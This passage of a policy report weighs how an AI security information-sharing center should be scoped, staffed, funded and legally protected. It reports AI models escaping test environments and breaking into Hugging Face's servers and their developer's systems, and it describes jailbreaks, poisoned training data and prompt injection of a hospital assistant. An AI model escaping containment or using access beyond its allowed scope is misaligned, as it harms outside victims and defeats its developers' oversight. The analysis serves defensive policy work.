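Anthropic has since drafted one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The draft rates a jailbreak on how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much effort it takes to use, and how easily attackers can find it. Anthropic adds the scores to get a level from 0 to 4, each meant to be several times more serious than the one below. A jailbreak that offers nothing beyond existing tools gets a 0 whatever its other scores. Raters may raise the level, for example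 when no fix is likely soon, but may not lower it.

A rating can therefore go out of date. In one of Anthropic's hypothetical examples, a jailbroken model finds Log4Shell, a flaw in Log4j. The jailbreak would have been severe in December 2021, when no other tool could find the flaw, but the same behavior rates a 0 today because every scanner detects it. A center that used such a scale would need to date each rating and repeat the comparison as new models came out.

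Based on Anthropic's account of the evidence, the Amazon finding would probably also rate a 0. But Anthropic drafted the scale after the dispute, and the model in question was its own. A shared center could have provided a more credible assessment by asking CAISI and several developers to run the same test in the first few days. It is unclear whether that would have shortened the 18 days. Anthropic had told the public by the evening of June 12 that other models could do the same, and the restrictions stayed. A neutral comparison might have persuaded officials if they distrusted Anthropic's, but no jailbreak test would have settled the matter if they were mainly worried about which foreigners could use the most capable models. A sharing center would also have had no power over export controls.

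In response to the episode, Anthropic promised to notify the government quickly of significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, to share its new safeguards for testing, and to join the AI cybersecurity clearinghouse. It also opened a program for outside researchers to report jailbreaks that help with hacking. These steps give Anthropic and officials more information, but other developers whose models have the same weakness would learn of it only if Anthropic or officials told them.

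### The July incident at Hugging Face

The intrusion at Hugging Face that OpenAI disclosed on July 21 was unusual because OpenAI's own models carried it out after escaping from a test. OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman called it "a significant security incident during evaluation of our models" (Fatimah, 2026, *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup*), and the company pledged to support a joint investigation. In a statement, Clem Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, thanked OpenAI for its cooperation and said that no single company "working in secret" would solve AI safety (Fortune, 2026).

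Three days after the disclosure, Forlini's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026) reported growing calls for a fuller account. By the end of the month, OpenAI had found that the models had affected more outside organizations and services than it first reported, according to *OpenAI Discloses Additional Details on AI Model Test Escape* (2026), a notice from Thailand's national response team, ThaiCERT. OpenAI published a technical report in August. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), which draws on that report, the models had run their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. They had also broken into OpenAI's internal systems, where they could read 956 stored secrets.

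A center could have helped most with the outside organizations. If OpenAI had sent the center indicators on the day OpenAI understood what had happened, every company that hosts AI models could have searched its logs at once, including those OpenAI did not yet know were affected. OpenAI may have warned the known victims privately before it told the public, so the gain could have been as little as a few days for a few companies. An existing ISAC could also have done this, since a server's owner looks for the same traces whether the intruder was a person or a model.

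OpenAI saw the warning signs weeks beforehand, and in the same week as the disclosure it published a separate post about the same unreleased model escaping from other test environments. The people who could have stopped the test didn't need a sharing center to get this information, because OpenAI already had it, but other developers might have used it. Anthropic and Meta have since said that their models also hacked real systems during testing. If the three companies had shared reports of near misses as they happened, each could have tightened its tests after the first one. Whether that was possible depends on when the near misses happened, which the companies would have to disclose, and on whether they would have recognized an odd test result as worth reporting.

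Hugging Face also needed a model it could use to defend itself, which ISACs don't usually provide. It ended up using an open model from Z.ai, one of the Chinese companies that American agencies later accused of copying US models. A center with frontier developers among its members could arrange in advance for victims to get emergency access to the best defensive models. This would be a service rather than information sharing, but a company under attack might value it more than another alert.

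The incident doesn't fit neatly into either category, model vulnerability or intrusion. Nobody had jailbroken or poisoned the models, and the hosting companies could treat the event as an ordinary break-in. The useful lesson for other developers was how the models had behaved and why the test environment failed to contain them, which a list of network addresses would not convey.

### How wide the scope should be

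The best argument for limiting the center to intrusions is that it could be useful soon. Formats for sharing indicators already exist, members' security teams know how to use the indicators, and a leaked alert does limited harm. DHS has worked with such information for years. Model vulnerabilities would stay with the developers, the Forum and the CERT Coordination Center, whose staff are better placed to test them. The center would add little to what IT-ISAC already does, however, unless frontier developers gave it their records of attackers who use their models.

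Supporters of a broad scope can point out that victims often don't know which kind of problem they have. If a hospital's AI assistant follows hidden instructions in an email and sends patient records to a stranger, the hospital sees only that data was stolen. The email's sender is an intruder whose address others could block, the assistant's susceptibility to hidden instructions is a model vulnerability, and the permission to send records outside was the hospital's own mistake. A center that handled only intrusions might circulate the address but never tell the developer about the weakness, which the next attacker would exploit from another address. Excluding model vulnerabilities would also leave out both risks the White House gave as examples when it proposed the AI-ISAC.

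A center that handled model vulnerabilities as well as intrusions could not safely send working jailbreaks to all its members, but if it removed the technique from every report, developers would learn too little. It would also need specialists who can tell a repeatable weakness from a lucky attempt, and they are scarce. A frontier developer that doubted the center's security could keep its most serious findings within the Forum.

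The center could avoid much of this by taking all reports through a single intake and then handling them on two tracks. The hospital would report once, in its own words, without deciding what sort of problem it had. Staff would then determine which information other organizations could act on without the developer's help. They would send the attacker's address to all members within hours, marked GREEN. They would send the details of the assistant's weakness, marked AMBER+STRICT or RED, only to developers whose models might share it, and would tell other members plainly if they should switch something off. Both would carry the same reference number, so that a later report about the same weakness reached the same people.

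Even with the restricted track, some developers would want to wait for a fix while operators would want a warning at once. The center would need a rule, agreed before the first case, on how long a developer may delay a warning and who can overrule the developer. It would also need someone responsible for reports that belong on both tracks, such as the one on the poisoned dataset, because everyone would receive the dataset's hash but only a few would receive its trigger phrase.

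On the evidence from 2026, two tracks are the better design, but they need not open at the same time or have the same operator. The intrusion track could start with the tools that ISACs already use. The restricted track could begin as an agreement with the CERT Coordination Center and CAISI to test and route the reports it receives, so DHS would not have to hire a second set of experts. If developers refused to join the restricted track, the intrusion track would still work, but hospitals and utilities would have to rely on each developer's own notices about weaknesses in its models.

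## Who would join and who would pay

The Action Plan does not specify the AI-ISAC's members or budget, and it is hard to settle one without the other. Each new member reduces what the others have to pay but makes leaks more likely. A group as small as the Frontier Model Forum can keep a jailbreak secret, but each member of an AI-ISAC that size would have to pay a large share of the costs.

### Possible members

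Seven kinds of member are plausible, including developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run.

| Possible member | What it could contribute | What risk it would add |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developers | Records of attackers who use their models; tests and fixes for jailbreaks | May exploit a competitor's report or delay a warning about their own product |
| Cloud and chip companies | Traces of intrusions on the servers that hold models; signs that one customer is using many accounts | Some sell models themselves or own stakes in developers |
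| Developers of open-weight models | Knowledge of how people strip safeguards from downloaded copies | Can't repair copies already in use; several leading ones are Chinese |
| Firms that build on models | Early news of failures in real products | Numerous, with uneven security |
| Infrastructure operators | Evidence of actual harm, and of which warnings they could use | Thousands of recipients; public bodies may have to release documents on request |
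| Researchers | Jailbreaks and poisoned data that they find before attackers do | Often want to publish; hard to vet one by one |
| Foreign companies | News of attacks that start in other countries | Their governments may demand what they learn; export rules may bar some reports |

Membership is hardest to decide for open-weight developers. A jailbreak that works on a downloadable model may also work on a closed one, so American companies that release open-weight models would have plenty to share. But DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai, which US agencies have accused of copying American models, release them too, and the center could hardly send those companies reports on adversarial distillation. Yet Hugging Face used a Z.ai model to defend itself in July, so a flaw in that model would have mattered to an American company. The center could accept reports from such developers and publish warnings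 about their models without admitting the developers as members.

Other foreign companies are usually screened, as they are at IT-ISAC. In May 2026, NIST sought members for a research consortium. It encourages foreign organizations to apply and vets them before they sign an agreement. The consortium does not accept individuals. The same rule at an AI-ISAC would exclude many of the independent researchers who find jailbreaks, though they could still send it reports without being members.

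At least one existing center, Australia's CI-ISAC, spans sectors. According to its *Strength in Numbers*, it admits operators from every sector that the country's critical infrastructure law covers, along with local governments and industry associations. The Action Plan seems to describe roughly the same membership, with AI developers added.

### Candor and reach

Suppose, for illustration, that each member has a 1 percent chance of leaking a given report, independently of the others. The chance that at least one member leaks it is about 6 percent with six members (1 − 0.99⁶), about 40 percent with 50, and over 99 percent with 500. Halving each member's chance of leaking would lower the figure for 500 members only to about 92 percent.

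Leaks also do lasting damage to trust. *The Economic Incentives for Sharing Security Information* (Gal-Or and Ghose, 2005) describes two cases involving CERT, the reporting center at Carnegie Mellon. The security company NGSS broke off relations with CERT in January 2003, claiming that CERT had passed NGSS's vulnerability reports to outsiders, including potential competitors. In the other case, a hacker intercepted CERT documents about a flaw in Sun Microsystems software and posted the details to a public mailing list.

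Under IT-ISAC's *Membership Agreement*, a member can recover at most twice its last year's dues if the center breaches confidentiality. For a Gold member that is $50,000, too little to matter to a developer whose unreleased model had become easier to steal. Small groups work partly because members don't need to rely on such clauses. If a report leaks from a group of six companies, the company that wrote it has only five others to suspect.

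The argument for a large group is that most potential victims are outside the small one. A developer can fix its model, but only a hospital can disconnect the hospital's AI assistant. Even the Frontier Model Forum has a mandate to build information sharing among industry, civil society and government, not just among developers. However, a larger group can be less useful as well as less secret. The Frontier Model Forum (2026) warns that a badly scoped channel can be "too broad to be actionable". A chip designer, a dairy cooperative and a rural hospital would soon stop joining a weekly call if only five minutes of it were relevant to each of them.

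### What membership tiers can do

Most existing membership tiers determine a member's price, services and votes, but have little effect on which confidential information it can see. At IT-ISAC, a Gold member gets two guaranteed board seats and can make 1,000 automated requests a day to the center's data platform, compared with 300 for a Bronze member, according to its brochure. In its membership agreement, IT-ISAC promises to make information available to all members on a "non-discriminatory basis". The Australian center gives every member the same services, regardless of fee.

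The IT-ISAC agreement has two provisions that an AI center could use. The center may withhold or delay information for some members if it reasonably decides that disclosure could cause substantial harm. A member can also mark a submission "Trending & Analysis Only", so the center's analysts can study it but other members never see it in raw form. A developer might be willing to submit the exact wording of a jailbreak on those terms, and the analysts could then recognize the same technique in a later report from another company.

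An AI-ISAC could therefore separate what a member pays from what it sees, roughly as follows.

| Tier | Who belongs | What they receive | What they owe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core | Frontier developers, and cloud companies that host their models | Full reports on model vulnerabilities they can test or fix | Regular reports, strict secrecy, the highest dues |
| Product | Firms that build on models, large operators with security teams | Early notices and protective steps for the models they use | Moderate dues, reports of failures |
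| Alert | Small utilities, hospitals and local governments | Threat indicators and plain instructions | Little or nothing |
| Contributor | Researchers, some foreign companies | An answer to each report and published warnings | No dues, a promise not to publish too early |

An American open-weight developer could join the core if it had the staff to test reports. A chip company that hosts no models would usually fit better in the product tier, unless a reported flaw was in its own hardware.

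In this arrangement, the core may withhold too much information from the lower tiers. A developer that receives a report about a competitor's model has no particular reason to pass a warning down, and the competitor has a reason to stop it. The center could require staff to issue a notice to the lower tiers for every report in the core, or to record why they had not. Tiers also create resentment if a product company pays a sizable fee and then learns that the core knew about its problem for a month.

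### Why members take and do not give

Even companies that never leak may prefer to listen. Gordon, Loeb and Lucyshyn (2003), in *Sharing Information on Computer Systems Security*, model two companies that form a sharing center. Company *i* spends x_i on security and passes on a fraction θ_i of what it learns, from 0 (nothing) to 1 (everything). Its probability of a breach, P_i, falls when it spends more and when it receives more from company *j*. If a breach would cost it L_i, it chooses its spending to minimize

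P_i(x_i, θ_j x_j) · L_i + x_i

which is the expected loss from a breach plus the cost of preventing one.

In the simplest version, a dollar's worth of shared information replaces a dollar of a company's own spending. For example, two identical companies might each spend $10 million on security if they were alone. If a rule required both to share half of what they learn, each would spend $6.67 million and get the other $3.33 million of protection from its partner. Both would be as secure as before and spend a third less.

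If A then stops sharing, B receives nothing and returns to spending $10 million. A still receives half of what B learns, worth $5 million, so it needs to spend only $5 million. This saves A another $1.67 million and leaves B with no reason to keep sharing. Gordon and colleagues conclude that when companies choose for themselves, the only equilibrium is for neither to share.

The model assumes that passing on information costs nothing and that neither company profits when the other suffers a breach. The temptation still arises because a company that receives more help spends less on its own security and then has less to give back. Even when sharing is enforced, each company spends too little on security because it ignores the benefit to its partner.

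Sharing information can leave a company slightly less secure. In one of the paper's examples, a company that shares cuts its own security spending so far that its probability of a breach rises from about 0.185 to 0.194 percent. The company is still better off because it saves more than it expects to lose. But the paper's economic model leaves out harm to anyone outside the center. This omission matters a great deal for AI developers. If an attacker steals an AI model and uses it against a pipeline, the pipeline's owner bears losses that result from the developer's lower security spending.

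Other assumptions only partly fit AI developers. Customers may leave a company after a jailbreak and go to a competitor, so the incentive to keep quiet about jailbreaks is probably stronger than the model predicts. The theft of model weights may be different, because a thief who can run a copy becomes a new competitor to every developer, which gives them all some reason to help prevent it. The companies in the model also make their choices only once, whereas the six Forum members deal with one another all the time. If one company stopped contributing, the others might stop sending it anything within months. This threat works only if the others notice, which is much easier in a group of six than in one of 500.

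The paper cites a 2002 survey in which fewer than 10 percent of respondents said their company notified an ISAC after a security incident, and about 48 percent said their company notified nobody. ISACs were only a few years old then, so the survey is poor evidence about sharing today, but it fits the model's prediction.

### When competitors do share

Gal-Or and Ghose reach a more hopeful conclusion by including customers in their model. In it, two companies sell similar products. Each decides how much to invest in security and how much information to share, and then both set prices. Sharing can hurt a company if the information leaks and frightens its customers. Sharing also benefits the competitor, because customers have more confidence in a company that learns from others.

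A company might still share, because a competitor with more confident customers can raise its price, which lets the first company charge more too. The more interchangeable their products are, the more both companies fear a price war and value this effect, so stiffer competition can increase sharing. Larger companies also share more in the model, because they gain from added confidence on more sales.

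The incentive to share depends on the gain in customers' confidence. Gal-Or and Ghose find that, in their symmetric case, neither company shares anything if sharing instead makes customers more suspicious of the competitor's product. Competition also discourages sharing when the shared information lowers the cost of each unit sold, because a competitor with lower unit costs can cut its prices.

Frontier developers fit some of this, since they are large and many customers can switch between models. But customers can't reward sharing that they never hear about, which is another reason for the Forum to publish counts of its reports and fixes. The point about unit costs applies to some kinds of sharing more than others. A filter that checks every request costs more as use grows, so a developer that explains how to run one cheaply helps its competitor lower prices. Telling the competitor which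 jailbreak to block helps it do so much less.

Gal-Or and Ghose also assume that companies share truthfully. A developer could satisfy a weak rule by submitting old jailbreaks it had already fixed, so the center's staff would have to test submissions. Like Gordon and colleagues, Gal-Or and Ghose model only two companies, both with information to share. In these models, a small water utility that reads alerts without ever contributing is a free rider, but it does the developers no harm because sending one more copy of an alert costs almost nothing.

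### Rules that reward sharing

Gordon and colleagues propose a charge that would make each member care about the others' losses. The center would bill each member for the others' actual losses and pay it a fixed sum equal to the losses expected if everyone shared fully and spent the right amount. If every member does this, the bills and payments cancel out on average. If a member withholds information and the others lose more as a result, its bill goes up.

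The scheme requires the center to verify every loss and to know how each company's spending affects its chance of a breach. Nobody could confidently estimate either for stolen model weights. Gordon and colleagues mention simpler tools, including variable fees, subsidized insurance and regulation, but warn that a careless design could reward security breaches.

An AI-ISAC could easily start by offering a discount on dues for useful reports, provided analysts judged their usefulness instead of counting submissions. The discount would matter to a medium-sized software firm but not to a frontier developer. For developers, the better reward is the information itself, so the core tier could require regular contributions. This would go further than IT-ISAC, whose agreement does not require members to disclose anything. The rule would need an exception for a company that genuinely has nothing to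 report.

The order of joining may matter too, because in Gal-Or and Ghose's model, both companies share more when one commits to sharing before the other decides. DHS might therefore do better to get a public commitment from one or two large developers first than to wait for all of them to agree on terms. Sharing also gets closer to the level that is best for society when a center coordinates it than when companies act alone, as long as the members don't use the center to agree on prices.

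### Four ways to pay

Membership dues give a center the most independence from government, and they can vary by member. FS-ISAC sets them by a firm's exposure to cyber risk, using measures such as assets, revenue and clearing customers. The Australian center uses an organization's size and how much of it attackers can reach. An AI center could use a developer's revenue or number of users, but a careful developer would then pay as much as a reckless one of the same size. Any dues will exclude some organizations. After the MS-ISAC introduced fees, one of its representatives said staff were "struggling with the passion and empathy" they felt about removing services from those who did not pay, Route Fifty reported. The MS-ISAC hoped to offer a basic connection to any organization, member or not, but was still working out how.

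Federal funding solves that problem for as long as it lasts. It is also justified, because a warning that protects a hospital also protects its patients, who pay no dues. But the MS-ISAC's loss of federal support shows the danger of relying on federal money alone.

A mixed budget would limit the damage if Congress or DHS withdrew its funding. Company dues could pay for the analysts, the platform and the testing of model vulnerabilities, while federal money paid for free membership for small operators. Without the federal money, the center would lose the free memberships but could keep its staff and archive. The drawback is that companies and the government would each set their own conditions, and each may hope that the other will pay for the unglamorous work.

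A few large companies could pay for the entire AI-ISAC. This would be the fastest route, and large companies have shown that they are willing to set up security bodies. In February 2026, JPMorgan Chase, Mastercard, AT&T, Berkshire Hathaway Energy and others launched an Alliance for Critical Infrastructure, as some operators lost faith in the federal government's help (Geller 2026, *New cybersecurity industry coalition aims to lead US critical infrastructure protection*). In AI, the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI) funds its services with members' dues, and a separate organization, OASIS, provides its governance, according to CoSAI's *Join Us*. But the few companies that paid for an AI-ISAC would expect a say in what it does.

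### An illustrative sum

FS-ISAC spent $45.9 million in 2024, according to tax filing data published by ProPublica. IT-ISAC, at the low end of the range, took in $1.7 million. As an illustration, the table divides each sum equally among members for three possible membership sizes. It does not forecast what an AI-ISAC would cost.

| Number of members | Each pays, on FS-ISAC's spending | Each pays, on IT-ISAC's revenue |
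|---|---|---|
| 6 | $7.65 million | $283,000 |
| 50 | $918,000 | $34,000 |
| 500 | $91,800 | $3,400 |

Dividing the cost by the number of members treats it as fixed, although 500 members would need more support staff than six members would. FS-ISAC's filing also lists executives of two related projects, Sheltered Harbor and FDX, so its budget covers more than a warning service. FS-ISAC's pay averages about $156,000 per employee, including executives. An AI center would have trouble hiring at that level because specialists who can test frontier models can earn far more from the developers.

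Equal fees are unrealistic for members this varied. Even if 500 members split the cost of a center of FS-ISAC's size, a small utility would pay about 61 times the $1,495 that the smallest public bodies now pay the MS-ISAC. If six frontier developers instead paid $3 million each, 44 cloud companies and other large firms paid $500,000 each, and 450 operators paid $13,000 each, the center would raise $45.85 million, almost the same total as with equal fees. Only $5.85 million of that would come from the operators. If they paid nothing, the six developers could make up the difference for a little under $1 million more each, or the government could cover it for a small fraction of what it used to spend on the MS-ISAC and the elections center.

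The number of funders affects stability more than affordability. If one of six equal members left, the other five would each have to pay $9.18 million, a fifth more than before. If one developer left the tiered version, the center could cover the 6.5 percent loss of income from a modest reserve, but it would have no replacement for that developer's reports.

### Keeping funders from setting the agenda

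In the tiered example, six companies supply 39 percent of the money. If votes were proportional to dues, those companies would need only a few allies to control the center. They might direct its analysts toward distillation, which costs developers money, and away from the manipulated assistants that worry hospitals. Existing centers offer little guidance on how to prevent this. IT-ISAC says its board is made up of Gold-level members, and Space ISAC gives each founding member a board seat for as long as it keeps paying.

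Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy (2026), in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, consider the same conflict in a proposed body that would test frontier models before release. The body would be modeled on FINRA, the industry-funded organization that oversees American stockbrokers. The article compares companies that fund their own evaluators to the bond issuers who paid for their own credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. FINRA guards against this conflict by requiring public governors to outnumber industry representatives. But the public members' interests can change over time and move the board away from public priorities, which the article calls "composition drift".

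A sharing center doesn't license or grade companies, so for most of its work, taking their money creates a milder conflict of interest than it would for a body that does. Developers have little reason to suppress a malicious server's address, for example. A warning about a funder's own product is more difficult. Suppose analysts want to tell hospitals to disconnect an AI assistant, but the company that makes it, which pays the center $3 million a year, asks them to wait two more weeks. A public majority on the board would help only if the board met in time. The center would also need rules that its staff decide on individual warnings, that the affected company can comment but not veto, and that board members can't take part in decisions about their employers' products.

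Nguyen and colleagues would also have different funders pay for different functions. Companies would pay for shared testing equipment, but none of their money would go to defining what counts as safe. An AI-ISAC could similarly use developers' dues for its platform and testing, and money from other sources for the few people who decide when to warn operators. Operators could elect a fixed number of directors regardless of what they paid. Nguyen and colleagues also want seats for allied governments and public interest groups. That suits a standards body better than a sharing center, where a foreign government's seat might discourage companies from reporting. Allies could still receive finished warnings without a seat.

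None of these rules deals with a funder that threatens to leave. IT-ISAC's members can quit at any time, forfeiting only the rest of the year's dues. Nguyen and colleagues recommend multi-year commitments of both money and model access for the testing body, so that a company can't quietly withdraw either one. An AI-ISAC could ask core members for three years of dues and a minimum standard of reporting. The dues would be simple to enforce, but a developer that wanted to punish the center could still send it only its least interesting reports, and the analysts might not notice for a long time.

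## Whether companies would share with a center led by government

A developer that pays its membership dues can still keep its most serious findings from the center, and its lawyers may advise it to. Someone suing the company might use a report as evidence, or the report might reach a regulator or the press. Sending it might also break antitrust or export-control law. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 removes some of these risks for some kinds of information, but it is due to expire on December 11, 2026. Much of the remaining risk depends on who runs the center.

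### What a developer risks by reporting

Suppose a developer finds that a customer used a jailbreak to make the developer's model help break into several companies. If the developer tells a center, the customer might sue because the developer shared account records, and the victims might sue because the report shows that the developer knew about the jailbreak. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 blocks suits over the sharing, provided that the information is a threat indicator and the company has removed personal details it knows to be unrelated to the threat. The law would not block the victims' suit, because that suit would be about the model's weakness.

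Regulators could also use the report against the developer. The 2015 law bars federal, state and local governments from using shared indicators to regulate a company's lawful activities. But agencies may draw on indicators when they write cybersecurity rules, and may use them to investigate certain crimes, including computer fraud. Most companies that report a break-in are its victims, so this should not worry them. A developer whose own model broke into another company's servers, as OpenAI's did in July, might hesitate to report it, although prosecutors would normally have to prove intent.

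The 2015 law protects companies best against public disclosure. Federal agencies must withhold indicators from freedom of information requests. State and local governments have the same exemption, so a city-owned water utility could receive a warning without having to release it. A company also keeps its trade secret rights and legal privileges in what it shares with the federal government. A separate part of the U.S. Code, which does not depend on the 2015 law, gives similar protection to incident reports that companies voluntarily submit to CISA.

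Antitrust law is a concern because frontier developers compete with each other. The 2015 law lets competitors exchange indicators and help each other against cyber threats, but it does not permit boycotts or the exchange of customer lists. These limits are a problem for countering adversarial distillation, where the most useful warning may be the name of a customer to refuse. Three developers who read the same warning and each decide alone to close an account are probably safe, but a court might call it a boycott if they agree to close it together.

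Meserole, who runs the Frontier Model Forum, told Congress in June that antitrust constraints had prevented even basic industry conversations about how to counter distillation, according to Legis1, which covers Congress. Yet Bloomberg had reported two months earlier that three of the Forum's members were already sharing information to detect distillation. Both accounts could be true if the companies felt free to compare what they had seen but not to discuss how to respond.

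Official advice comes too slowly to help in an emergency. Schnabel and Crane write in Just Security that an opinion from the Federal Trade Commission or a review by the Justice Department often takes months. The government's general guidelines on collaboration between competitors, which gave companies some reassurance, are no longer in force.

Export controls create a different problem for sharing. Under US rules, showing controlled technical information to a foreign national can count as an export even if both people are in the United States. A developer can tell a US agency about a dangerous finding with little risk of breaking these rules, but the risk rises when a center passes the details to members whose engineers come from many countries. The rules mostly exempt published information, so a company could be legally safer posting a finding on the internet than sending it in confidence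 to a few competitors.

The 2015 law allows companies to share indicators (technical signs of hacking) "notwithstanding any other provision of law", which might override export rules. It would be much harder to argue that instructions for making a pathogen, written by a jailbroken model, are an indicator.

### How the risks change with the leader

The table assumes that the 2015 law is in force and that the report qualifies as a threat indicator.

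| Risk | Center run by DHS | Private center with government as partner | Companies alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lawsuits over sharing | Protected if the report goes through the official DHS channel | Protected between companies; reports to government should use the DHS channel | Protected between companies |
| Regulatory action | Many agencies see the report, but the law limits how they use it | Agencies see what the center forwards | Agencies learn only if someone tells them or another law requires a report |
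| Public disclosure | Indicators are exempt; other records of the center may not be | The center's own files are normally outside freedom of information law | No public records, though courts can still demand documents |
| Antitrust claims | Exchange of indicators is exempt; an official's presence does not excuse a boycott | Same exemption; neutral staff can keep competitors' data apart | Same exemption, but nobody independent to vouch for the discussions |
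| Export violations | Little risk in the first report, more when DHS passes it to members | Depends on how the center screens members and their staff | Same risk, with no official at hand to ask |

When a company reports to the government, its protection from lawsuits depends partly on how it sends the report. To be protected, a company that sends an indicator electronically normally has to use a channel that the law required DHS to build. The law makes an exception for companies reporting to their own federal regulator, which helps banks but not AI developers, because they have no comparable regulator. A developer that emails a jailbreak to a researcher at CAISI may therefore have less protection than one that fills in the DHS form.

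The President can open an additional channel at another agency by certifying to Congress 30 days in advance that the government needs it. The law excludes the Defense Department, including the NSA. A center led by the Commerce Department or the Treasury could therefore offer the same protection without a new law, but DHS can already offer it.

Developers may be reluctant to share indicators with DHS because it has to pass them to other agencies, including the Commerce, Defense and Justice departments. DHS can delay or edit reports in the automated system only under controls that the heads of all those agencies have agreed on. It therefore can't promise a developer that the Commerce Department, which enforces export controls, won't see a report. The ban on using indicators to regulate ought to discourage an order like the one that took Anthropic's models offline in June. But officials could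 argue that they were preventing a specific threat of serious harm, which the law allows, or that the jailbreak was never an indicator.

A private center could hold a report while it and the member decided what to forward, as FS-ISAC does for banks. Companies could also run a center with no government role, but the government might still learn the same information from someone else. The June restrictions followed a report by Amazon's researchers, so Anthropic would have gained nothing by staying silent.

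A private center with the government as a partner looks like the best of these arrangements for reports about a developer's own weaknesses. Developers would have some control over who learned what, and the center could still pass urgent warnings to CISA. The choice matters less for ordinary intrusions, because the law clearly covers the indicators and they reveal little about the victim.

### What counts as a threat indicator

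The law defines a cyber threat indicator as information "necessary to describe or identify" any of several things, including "a method of defeating a security control" and a security vulnerability. Congress wrote the definition in 2015 with ordinary computer systems in mind. Under the law, a security control protects the confidentiality, integrity or availability of an information system or the information in it.

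A jailbreak fits if it makes a hospital's assistant reveal patient records, because it defeats a safeguard that protects confidential information. It fits less well if it makes a public chatbot explain how to grow a dangerous pathogen, because that safeguard protects people outside the system and the system itself is not harmed. A jailbreak that produces working attack code falls between these cases. The company could describe it as a method that threatens other people's computers, but a cautious lawyer might want a court to confirm that interpretation before relying on it.

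A poisoned dataset is an easier case. Corrupting data so that systems trained on it will misbehave is an attack on integrity, and companies have shared technical indicators like the file's hash for years. The hidden trigger phrase would probably also count as a way to exploit a vulnerability, at least if it makes the model ignore a security control.

Distillation is the hardest of the three. The copier pays for access, and the model answers as designed. The law excludes any action that "solely involves a violation of a consumer term of service", and the copier may have done nothing more than break the developer's terms. A developer could reply that a business contract isn't a consumer term, or that the copier also used stolen logins or false identities. The developer's argument is stronger when the copier extracts the model's hidden reasoning, which the developer keeps confidential, than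 when it collects answers any customer can see.

Michael Daniel, the former White House official, now leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, through which companies share threat intelligence. He said in Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026) that he could make a good argument that the law's existing definitions cover much of what AI requires, but that it would "absolutely" benefit from an update that included distillation. Such an argument may be enough for a company that already wants to share, but it is less useful to a lawyer who has an hour to decide whether a report could lead to a lawsuit.

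### A law that keeps expiring

The law was written to last ten years and lapsed on September 30, 2025. Congress revived it that November in the legislation that ended a government shutdown, and has since extended it for short periods, with further gaps between some of them. In September 2026, Public Law 119-103 moved the expiry date to December 11, EconoTimes reported. Companies remain protected for information they shared while the law was in force, but they can't know whether information they share in the future will be protected.

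On December 8, the House introduced a bipartisan spending bill that would fund the government through March 19, 2027, and extend the cyber information-sharing law again. Matishak (2026), in *Major cyber info-sharing law would get a brief reprieve*, reported the introduction but no vote.

Rand Paul, the Republican who chairs the Senate's homeland security committee, has refused to allow a long renewal of the law unless Congress also restricts government pressure on social media companies. His complaint is mostly about the past conduct of CISA, the agency, and has little to do with the law's contents. Gary Peters, the committee's senior Democrat, has accused him of confusing the agency with the law. The administration wants a simple extension, according to *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law* (Starks, 2026).

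Starks also describes a November 1 letter in which 35 business groups asked for ten more years. They argued that AI systems can now exploit a flaw so soon after finding it that defenders need to share information faster, and that how fast they can do so depends on legal certainty. The House version of the annual defense bill includes the ten-year extension, but the Senate version does not. The extension's prospects may improve in January, when Democrats take control of the Senate. Maggie Hassan, who is expected to lead the committee, co-sponsored a ten-year extension.

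The business groups may overstate how much sharing depends on the law. Daniel told Roll Call that he had not seen "too much change" in sharing without a long-term extension. He thought the uncertainty may have discouraged new organizations from starting to share or from sharing more. If he is right, the short extensions do little harm to FS-ISAC, whose members have exchanged warnings for decades, but could do more harm to an AI-ISAC, which would have to persuade every member to join.

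### Closed meetings after CIPAC

A center also needs a way to talk to officials in private. Infrastructure companies used to do this through the Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council (CIPAC), which DHS disbanded in March 2025. The Federal Advisory Committee Act normally requires a group that gives an agency collective advice to announce its meetings and hold them in public. DHS exempted CIPAC from that law, so a utility could describe a weakness to officials in a closed meeting.

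The exemption was narrower than its reputation suggested. CISA (2024) explained that only meetings meant to produce consensus advice had to take place under CIPAC, not those held just to give information or a briefing. CIPAC's records also remained subject to freedom of information requests, although agencies could withhold some of them.

An AI-ISAC could therefore have sent CISA a malicious address, or received a classified briefing, without a council. It would have needed one if developers and officials met regularly to agree on recommendations, such as how long a developer may delay a warning about its own model. Even so, the end of CIPAC discouraged information sharing as well as formal advice. *Washington Aims To Get Cyber Collaboration Back on Track* (2026), from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a research institute, reports that the oil and gas sector stopped sharing its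 cyber working group's findings with the government until DHS could restore legal protections.

ANCHOR-CI, which DHS launched on July 1, 2026, to replace CIPAC, again allows closed meetings. CIPAC was organized around the recognized sectors, but CyberScoop describes cross-sector councils in ANCHOR-CI for emerging threats such as newly discovered software flaws. AI developers could sit on one of these councils without belonging to a sector.

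Sources disagree about whether the new council, ANCHOR-CI, keeps CIPAC's legal protections. FDD wrote that it does. Health-ISAC's *DHS Revives Critical Infrastructure Threat Sharing, Without the Legal Shield Industry Wants* objects that the new charter drops the protection companies valued most, which was from antitrust and regulatory exposure. FDD is right that the council can still hold closed meetings. But CISA's 2024 explanation of CIPAC lists no protection from antitrust claims or lawsuits, so companies may have believed they had more protection than they did. That belief still mattered. Adrienne Lotto of the American Public Power Association told Congress that CIPAC's liability protections were critical to open dialogue, CyberScoop reported.

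The government also has more say over who attends under ANCHOR-CI. Industries chose their own representatives under CIPAC, but the director of CISA now has the final decision. This could help CISA bring the right companies together quickly in an emergency, but a private AI-ISAC could not be sure of sending the person its members trusted.

### Trust in 2026

Officials have good reasons to want developers' information. They could use it to warn infrastructure operators, and intelligence agencies may recognize an attacker that a developer knows only by an account number. The late disclosure of this year's escapes from tests also makes it hard for officials to accept companies choosing not to share. At the February summit, Andersen said the government wanted to "get that relationship right", Cybersecurity Dive reported.

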